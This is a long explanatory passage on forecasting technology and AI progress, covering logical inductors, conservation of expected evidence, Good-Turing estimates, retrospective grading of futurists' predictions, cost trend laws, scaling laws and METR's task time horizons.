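Suppose the price of the nth statement on day n kept falling below 95 cents. A trader could buy one share, wait until the theorem prover confirmed the statement, make at least 5 cents and start again. The trader would never have much more than a dollar at risk, and its profits would grow without limit. This would violate the criterion, so after some day the price can no longer fall below 95 cents. The same is true for 99 cents, or any other price below a dollar.

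For example, imagine a program that takes extremely long to run and always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The statement "on input 500, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, but confirming it means running the program. The prices of later statements of this kind will still approach $1 long before the runs finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy had good reason to trust the next one. Hilbert's confidence about transcendental numbers rested on a similar pattern.

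If very late digits of π have no pattern that an efficient method could use to predict them, the price of a contract that pays $1 if a given digit is 7 approaches 10 cents and stays there until someone computes the digit.

On this account, a probability for an unproved statement is justified if no efficient strategy could keep making money by betting against probabilities formed in the same way. This definition is reasonable and answers the objection that such probabilities make no sense. It does not show that any particular mathematician's probabilities are good.

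### What the market leaves out

A price of 99 cents doesn't come with a proof. The traders who pushed it up may have noticed only that earlier statements of the same form turned out true. Also, the guarantee is about long lists of statements, whereas people usually want odds on one conjecture. If that conjecture is provable, its price will eventually approach $1, but perhaps not until after the proof appears.

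There is also no general way to compute how long a price will take to converge. Suppose a formula could give, for any provable statement and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above that level. You could then find out whether any given statement was provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day past one of the deadlines when the price was too low. One of the searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never settles at $1. But no program can decide provability in general, so nobody can compute such deadlines.

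Something similar happens with forecasts of when a long search will end. For a list of programs that all eventually stop, the prices of "this program stops" approach $1. If none of the programs ever stops, the prices of "this program stops within a trillion steps" approach zero, as they do for any other computable limit. A search for a proof is a program that stops when it finds one. The theory therefore supports forecasts of whether a search will succeed, but a price near $1 on eventual success does not indicate when it will succeed.

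Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, and nobody can focus it on one conjecture. It also doesn't explain how people invent theories, since it tries every efficient way of detecting patterns.

Some of these limits apply to any computable method. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities for a language rich enough to contain arithmetic. If every arithmetical truth must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, so no computer can calculate them. The paper then relaxes the requirements by basing the probabilities on what is provable. The most natural version can be defined in arithmetic, but a computer still can't calculate it. A logical inductor avoids the problem because its prices can be inconsistent on any given day and must be fully consistent only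 in the limit.

### Expecting to change one's mind

A forecaster who expects to learn something must also decide what that expectation should do to today's forecast. Let H be the statement that somebody will prove a certain conjecture by 2035, and let E be a piece of evidence that may arrive next month. Either H comes true and E arrives, or H comes true and E does not, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

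By the definition of conditional probability, this is the same as

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next month, each weighted by how likely the forecaster is to hold it. So today's probability equals the expected value of next month's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, called this *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

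Suppose a specialist is testing a new method on an easier version of the conjecture and will have the result next month. The forecaster thinks the method has a 25% chance of working. If it works, the forecaster will put the probability of a full proof by 2035 at 75%, and if it fails, at 15%. Today's probability must therefore be 0.25 × 75% + 0.75 × 15%, which is 30%. The forecaster is certain to revise that figure next month and can't say today whether it will rise or fall, but the expected change is zero.

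A forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of a change, though people often conclude that this is impossible. In the example, the forecaster will probably lower the estimate, because a 75% chance of a 15-point drop balances a 25% chance of a 45-point rise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives a simpler case in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but you have a 1% chance of a very large change the other way. A consistent forecaster can't expect their estimate to be higher or lower, on average, than it is now.

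This limits how often a sceptic can expect to be persuaded. If your probability is 1%, you should give at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. If you gave a greater chance, the average of your future probabilities would be more than 1%, and you should already have raised your estimate. Carlsmith notes that, in general, the chance that a probability will ever grow x-fold can't exceed 1/x.

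Carlsmith used this kind of reasoning to correct himself. He had earlier put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that developers would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems exist. Without any new evidence about AI, he realised that he expected to be considerably more worried than that when he saw one, so his 5% was too low. The correction depends on trusting one's later judgement, however. He points out that a person with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they expect to panic on the plane.

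The usual derivation covers learning from observation, but Garrabrant and colleagues proved a similar result for learning by calculation. For lists of statements that a program can produce efficiently, a logical inductor's current probabilities approach its current expected values for the probabilities it will assign at a chosen later date.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much a forecaster should change their mind in total. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who follows the laws of probability, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

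The probability that two fair coins will both land heads starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero, a movement (squared change) of 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

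Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters can check for this excess movement without knowing what the right probabilities were.

### How surprised a good forecaster should be

Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, provides another check. A forecaster can calculate in advance how much of it to expect. Suppose they give an event a probability of 10%. If it happens, the surprisal is 3.32 bits, and if it does not, 0.15 bits. If the 10% is right, the average is

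0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits.

This average is the *entropy* of the forecast. It is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and close to zero for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's average surprisal should be close to the average entropy of their forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 possible advances in AI a 10% chance of happening within a year. If 10 of them happen, the average surprisal is 0.47 bits, as expected. If 30 happen, it is 1.10 bits. If the forecaster had given each a 30% chance, the average would have been 0.88 bits. The extra 0.22 bits come from setting the probabilities too low, an error the forecaster can avoid next year by raising them.

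The remaining 0.88 bits come from not knowing which advances will happen, and reducing them takes better information about each advance. For late digits of π, a similar reduction may be impossible. If the digits really are unpredictable, a forecaster can do no better than give each possible digit a 10% chance and expect 3.32 bits of surprisal every time. But this forecaster is never more surprised than expected, and the misses are not biased in one direction.

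A forecaster who is repeatedly surprised in the same direction is making an error they can correct. Many people have underestimated progress in AI, and they cannot excuse this by saying that discovery is unpredictable in principle. If discovery were merely unpredictable, well-calibrated forecasters would have overestimated progress about as badly as they underestimated it.

Average surprisal can miss a forecaster's errors. The clearest case is when every forecast is 50%, because the surprisal is then 1 bit whatever happens. So a forecaster should also compare how many events happened with how many they expected.

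Outcomes also often depend on each other, which makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, where one hard-to-compute digit of π makes the statements in a group either all true or all false. A forecaster is right to give each statement a 50% probability, but their record looks terrible after a large group turns out true. The same can happen in AI forecasting if one new training method leads to 30 advances in the same year. Those 30 surprises are closer to one surprise counted 30 times. Misses in the same direction over several years, with different causes, are much stronger evidence of bias.

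### The chance of something new

Everything so far assumes that the forecaster can name the possibilities. For ideas nobody has had yet, like nuclear power in 1900, a forecaster can only reserve some probability for things not on the list, and it is hard to know how much.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a method in the 1940s, while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. Imagine drawing coloured balls from an urn, putting each one back before the next draw. After n draws, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next ball will have a new colour is

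(number of colours seen exactly once) ÷ n.

This works because any ball in your sample could have been the last one drawn, and its colour would then have been new only if no other ball in the sample had it. So the fraction of balls with a one-off colour is an estimate of how often a draw from this urn adds a new colour to a sample of about this size.

The following list of 40 AI incidents is made up, to illustrate the calculation.

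| Kind of incident | Times seen |
|---|---|
| A chatbot reveals private data | 11 |
| A lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented | 8 |
| A scammer clones a relative's voice | 6 |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice | 4 |
| Three other kinds | 2 each |
| Five other kinds | 1 each |

Five of the 12 known kinds appear only once among the 40 incidents, so the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 5/40, or 12.5%. Raw frequencies would give a new kind no chance, since the known kinds account for all 40 incidents. If 12.5% is right, the chance of at least one new kind among the next ten incidents is 1 − 0.875^10, or about 74%. Having a probability makes this forecast much more useful than "something unexpected will happen", but it contains no information about what the new incident will be or how much harm it will do.

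The estimate depends on how someone sorts the incidents. If an analyst divided the data leaks by cause and three of the causes appeared only once, there would be eight one-off kinds and the estimate would rise to 20%. Two organisations with the same reports could therefore publish quite different figures, so they need to settle the categories before counting.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, which predicts how many new kinds a larger sample will contain. It also uses the numbers of kinds seen twice, three times and so on. For the invented list, it predicts about one new kind in the next ten incidents, which is plausible. It predicts none in the next 40, which contradicts the first prediction because the next 40 include the next ten. With so few incidents, the formula fails when used to predict far ahead.

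Even the basic estimate is rough for a short list. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its average squared error, in the worst case, at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. With 40 incidents, that corresponds to a typical error of 12 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate. The error shrinks as the list grows, but it can remain large in proportion to the true figure. If no kind appears exactly once, the estimate is zero, though the true chance might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, a difference that matters a great deal when the rare kinds are the catastrophic ones. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can avoid this problem without some assumption about how common the different kinds are.

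All these results also assume that the observations are independent random draws from one unchanging source. Geneticists can often come close to this. One application in *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) is deciding how many more genomes to sequence to find most of the variation in a population. The population's genes hardly change during the sequencing.

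AI research changes much faster. Suppose the 40 incidents all involved chatbots, and companies then release systems that can spend money and run software. The old list would no longer represent the incidents to come, and the estimate would probably be too low, because new abilities create new ways to go wrong. Incidents also influence one another, as when criminals copy a fraud they have read about, and journalists may report a kind of failure more often once it becomes familiar. An analyst could keep up with the changes by using only the latest incidents, but with ten incidents instead of 40, the typical error could be as high as 25 percentage points even if nothing changed.

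## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

One way to check forecasters is to collect old forecasts whose dates have passed and count how many came true. Few people have done this for technology forecasts looking ten or more years ahead. The old forecasts seldom came with probabilities, so graders usually can't calculate calibration or a Brier score. They report hit rates instead, which depend heavily on how hard the forecasts were and how strictly the graders judged them.

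### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism, which lists 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with backgrounds in science and industry to rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

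About 45% of the forecasts passed. Albright also sorted them into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". The communication forecast was also partly right about the technology, since optical fibres now carry laser light between continents. The worst-rated forecasts included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

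The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, later graded the same list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. His grading supports the earlier overall result, although counting the near misses would raise the share to 74%.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), he points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If the second list was less likely than the first, they must have given each of the 100 innovations on the first list a probability above 83%. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score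 with 45 successes would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Answering 50% every time would have earned a better score, 0.25.

So Kahn and Wiener were probably very overconfident, but they may still have known a lot. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts about the same list at the time, so it is hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were.

### Whether and when

Albright's panel mostly judged whether something had happened by 2000. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, were stricter about dates. In work for the US Department of Defense, they graded about 300 technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

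According to the summary in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the scoring rule allowed them larger errors. A 30-year forecast could miss by nine years and still count as a success.

Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would occur, while quantitative methods, such as extrapolating past data, were best at predicting when. This fits the distinction between event forecasts and trend forecasts, but the comparison isn't fair because the experts and the extrapolators chose their own subjects. Extrapolation requires a quantity that people already measure, and changes in such a quantity may be easier to date than the arrival of something new.

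In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help. Predictions about the effects of technologies were less accurate than predictions about the technologies themselves.

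Muehlhauser wanted better evidence about long horizons, so Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study from the firm behind the Defense Department work. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Year 2000* and the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*. The forecasts all looked at least ten years ahead and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Researchers could check 435, and using the same 30% rule, they counted 152 successes, or 35%. Technology forecasts did about average, at 37%, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18%.

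The study also compared forecasting methods. This table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Mathematical models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 1 |

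Almost all of the last row comes from one report, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the poor result of 16% may reflect that report more than experts in general. The report was an early use of the Delphi method, in which experts fill in questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own (National Research Council, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). Some of its forecasts were strange. One was that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", although the US Army had used the bazooka since 1942.

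Mullins found that forecasts were no less accurate when they looked further ahead. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those for more than 20 years ahead 36%. This conflicts with the 14% in the earlier study. The mixture of subjects may be the reason, since populations change more slowly than many technologies, but the two studies don't provide enough evidence to confirm this.

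Mullins also tried to provide the baseline that Albright lacked, estimating that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time. The calculation assumes that every event happens within 59 years and that the guesser picks a date at random. But with a new technology, much of the difficulty is knowing whether it will ever arrive. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds this baseline unconvincing. Mullins's claim that every method beat guessing is even weaker, because the statistical test could only detect methods that were clearly worse than guessing. The expert forecasts scored below 21%, but Mullins counted them as better than guessing because the shortfall could have been due to chance.

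A third result needs a similar correction. Fye and Mullins each found that forecasters were about as likely to predict an event too early as too late, but a timing error can't be measured for an event that hasn't happened. This excluded 187 of the 423 forecasts Mullins analyzed. If a technology never appears, any forecast that gave a date for it was too optimistic, but that forecast is left out of the average.

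Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study in which researchers considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had turned out right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters' success probably wasn't just luck.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached the most favourable verdict of these studies. They took 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements they felt qualified to judge. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, a system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally, and graders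 could also give partial credit.

The authors describe the overall accuracy as "quite high". They too found a large gap between fields. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were far more accurate than forecasts about weapons and other physical effects.

They made several choices that helped the forecasters, such as dropping statements that were too vague to grade and not penalising technologies for arriving early. A technology that appeared in 2001 counted as a success for a 2020 forecast, whereas under Fye's rule it could have been a failure. But they also hurt the forecasters by rewriting claims that a technology was possible given enough research as predictions that it would exist. The graders also disagreed about what had already happened. For the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six graders answered "entirely true", one gave 0.7 and one gave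 zero.

These differences in method could easily explain much of the gap between "quite high" and 14%. The looser standard is reasonable for an army that wants to know which weapons it might face by 2020, but not for a company deciding which year to build a factory.

### How much depends on the grader

To find out whether forecasts about advanced AI deserved any trust, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of what they had written. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Karnofsky reports that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time, mostly on predictions for 30 or more years ahead. He thought Asimov's record was impressive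 because many of his correct predictions had not been obvious.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion. He took futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded their predictions as written, counting near misses as misses. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, and that Arb gave credit for statements that could not have been proved wrong because they said only that something "may well" happen.

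In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil rated 115 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as entirely correct and another 12 as essentially correct, for a total of 86%. Luu graded a different selection, which included predictions for 2019, but both men graded Kurzweil's prediction of telephones that translate between languages.

Kurzweil concedes that nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009. He defends the prediction because by that December there were popular translation apps for several kinds of phone, including one that translated speech between Spanish and English. Luu marks it wrong because the technology was "basically hopeless in 2010". Both could be right about the facts, since an app can be on sale and translate badly. The prediction didn't specify how well the telephones had to work or how many people had to use them. Kurzweil's grade is reasonable if the question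 is whether he saw where the technology was heading, but Luu's is better for someone who had planned to rely on the technology instead of an interpreter.

Graders can even agree on every rating and still report different scores. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Three were true if we count predictions whose mean rating rounds to 1. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, removes the raters who skipped many questions and counts 6 predictions as true by the median rating and 14 by the most common rating.

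Strict grading doesn't explain all of the futurists' poor results, though. Luu applied the same standard to nine predictions that the software engineer Steve Yegge made in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years, and gave him a score of 50%. Luu thinks Yegge did better because he knew his subject in detail, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but Luu chose Yegge because he remembered him as a good predictor, and Yegge was predicting less far ahead.

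### What the samples leave out

Even a fair grader can grade only forecasts that were written down clearly. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check. But nobody can grade a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without deciding what "reliable" means. Most graders discard such forecasts, so the hit rates describe people who wrote precisely, or subjects that are easy to be precise about. It is hard to know whether the discarded forecasts were better or worse.

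Forecasters can also raise their scores by predicting the obvious. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets that Luu counts, mostly by betting against people who had made rash claims. This takes good judgement, but betting this way will never predict a large change until the change is already very likely. Heinlein correctly predicted that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered the disease. Arb tried to account for easy predictions by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1, for things already generally known, to 5, for those with no existing trend to go on. That helps, although the raters had to imagine how hard a prediction had looked decades earlier.

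The most serious omission is the inventions that nobody forecast. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and *Welcome to the Future* quotes Arthur C. Clarke as saying that "no one had ever imagined or predicted such a thing". A study of forecasts made in 1870 for the year 1900 would contain no forecast of X-rays, so the failure to foresee them would not lower anyone's score. Clarke contrasted such surprises with inventions that people had expected, including flying machines, submarines, telephones, levitation and telepathy. A grader would see only the expected inventions, whether or not they were ever made.

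A hit rate is the share of predictions that came true, but people who worry about surprise want to know the share of important discoveries that somebody predicted. About 45 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts came true, so their hit rate is about 45% no matter how many innovations they missed. If 90 innovations of similar importance appeared between 1967 and 2000, they foresaw half of them, but if 900 appeared, they foresaw 5%.

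To measure the second share, a researcher would have to list the most important inventions of a period without looking at any forecasts, then search earlier forecasts for each one. None of these studies did so. It would be laborious, and it would bring back the problem of leniency, because the researcher would have to decide whether "inexpensive high-capacity, worldwide" communication counts as a prediction of the World Wide Web. The forum post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* (2025) proposes using language models to automate Arb's method. This could produce many more track records, but it wouldn't measure the second share, because each record would still contain only what the forecaster had thought of.

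The track records therefore provide little evidence for or against Popper's argument, because the samples leave out discoveries that depend on new concepts. A forecaster could be right about every invention people had imagined and still miss every discovery that, like X-rays, no one had imagined.

### Did steady trends make computing predictable?

The most consistent finding in these studies is that forecasts about computing were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright found this in forecasts from 1967, and Kott and Perconti found something similar in military forecasts from the 1990s. Fye and colleagues found it for forecasts about computers and robots.

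Albright attributes this to sustained trends. Computers became steadily cheaper and more capable, which made more complex uses possible. Lower costs also let more people experiment and contribute, and their work kept the trend going. A forecaster who knew in 1967 that computing would keep getting cheaper could work out that most businesses would one day use it, but there was no comparable trend to use in forecasting human hibernation.

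This is plausible, but the studies show only that computing forecasts did better, and there may be other reasons for that, such as those forecasts being easier. Businesses already used computers in 1967, so predicting that many more would do so was a modest step. Fye and colleagues say their data do not explain the difference. A proper test would compare forecasts of equal difficulty in fields with and without steady trends, which none of these studies did. The closest evidence is in Mullins, where the success of numerical extrapolation varied widely. It was right 68% of the time in a NASA report on space, but in only two of ten forecasts in a United Nations report on agriculture.

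The advice to look for sustained trends also relies on hindsight. The economist John Kay points out that someone writing in 1966 who projected past progress in transport, new materials and drugs would have expected far more than actually happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. The trends in transport, materials and drugs had also looked sustained at the time. The advice therefore helps only someone who can tell which trends will last, which is a separate forecasting problem.

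A forecast can also fail when the trend behind it is correct. Luu notes that many of the futurists he graded relied on Moore's law and still did badly. Some took it to mean that everything about computers would improve at the same rate, although by around 2000 engineering students were already learning why performance gains would slow. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that people would have many of them at home. He expected mobile phones to spread quickly, yet did not see that they would leave people with little use for the extra lines.

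## What measured trends can and cannot foretell

John Kay objected to trend forecasts because many trends look sustained until they stop. How much this matters depends on how often trends break and how large the errors are when they do. Researchers have measured this for the costs of dozens of products by forecasting from old data and comparing the forecasts with what happened next. Trends in AI are shorter and harder to interpret, but some of the same reasoning applies.

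### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law states that the cost of a technology changes by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt).

Here p(t) is the cost after t years, and μ is the yearly change in its logarithm, which is negative if the cost is falling. A μ of −0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year. Gordon Moore of Intel expected the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. Engineers later found similar patterns in other products, from hard drives to plastics, though most improve much more slowly.

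In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a law that depends on production instead of time:

p = a × x^(−w),

where x is the total number of units anyone has made so far, and a and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, for example, the cost falls by about 20% with every doubling.

The two laws usually give similar forecasts. If total production grows at a steady rate g, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = −wg. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from both laws with real costs. When one forecast was too high, the other usually was too, and by a similar amount.

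But the laws have different implications for a government considering solar subsidies. If Wright's law describes the cause, buying more panels makes them cheaper, whereas if costs simply fall with time, panels would have become cheaper anyway. A trend can therefore produce good forecasts without revealing what drives it.

### How the error grows

Costs never fall by exactly the same percentage every year. One way to handle this is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and treat each departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a *random walk with drift* instead. If y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, then

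y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with a typical size of K. In this model, shocks last. If a new process halves the cost this year, next year's forecast starts from the lower cost and doesn't assume a return to the old line.

To make a forecast, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then continues at that rate for τ years. The forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and since the variances of independent shocks add up, they contribute τK² to the expected squared error. The estimated drift will also be slightly off. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and continuing at the wrong rate for τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The expected squared error is therefore

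K² × (τ + τ²/m).

This table gives the typical error as a multiple of K, calculated as the square root of τ + τ²/m. It leaves out a correction that Farmer and Lafond make because K is also an estimate.

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

When a forecast covers a longer period than the data, uncertainty about the drift causes more of the error than future shocks do. A short record is therefore a poor basis for a long forecast, even if the trend looks very regular.

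Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past costs. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, beer and many chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. At each date in each record, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the preceding five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. Good and bad years each tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added one number to the model for this tendency, and the predicted errors then matched the real ones well. They chose that number to fit the errors, so some agreement was inevitable, but the same number worked for all 20 horizons. Beyond 11 years, there were signs that progress was slower than forecast.

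They applied the method to solar modules, which cost 82 cents per watt in 2013, and calculated about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high. Their formula puts the median price in 2030 at about 15 cents, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.18. The range is wide, but a company could still use it to decide whether to build a competing kind of power plant. They did not need to know how manufacturers would reduce the cost.

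The test does not fully answer Kay, though. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which someone forecasting at the time could not have done. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose, was among the 13 technologies they dropped. Its supporters had expected it to become cheap, and for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. The results show how well a trend predicts a technology's cost when we already know the technology kept improving, but they are weaker evidence of how to recognise such a technology early.

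### Scaling laws

The most regular trends in AI are in *training loss*. A language model's loss is its average surprisal at the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability.

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of the computing power, or *compute*, that developers use for training:

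L = (C₀/C)^α,

where C is compute, C₀ is a constant and α was about 0.05. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor that loss can't go below. A floor makes sense because text is partly unpredictable, and even a perfect model would sometimes be surprised by the next word.

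Such laws can work over a large range. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such predictions help a company decide whether an expensive training run is worthwhile.

A scaling law resembles Wright's law more than Moore's, because it relates improvement to an input rather than to the date. Forecasting the loss developers will reach by 2028 therefore also requires forecasting how much compute they will buy and how efficiently they will use it. The harder problem is that hardly anybody outside a laboratory cares about the loss itself. A bank, for example, can't infer from an 11% reduction in loss whether a model can break into its network.

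### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete, which is closer to what people care about. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

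METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which P is one half), and β determines how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

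Results vary a lot between tasks of the same length, which the curve doesn't show. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole period and 130.8 days (a little over four months) since 2023.

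The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) identifies a weak point in METR's method, which treats estimates of how long tasks take humans as exact. Allowing for errors in these estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error wouldn't change the doubling time, because it would multiply every horizon by the same number. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error depended on the length of the task, for instance if METR gave harder tasks to more capable people.

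One doubling may also not represent as much progress as another. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart may include some stretches that were much harder than others.

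### A forecast for the end of 2027

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Stronger models have appeared since, but when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The Opus estimate is a convenient starting point because it is below that limit and has a published error band.

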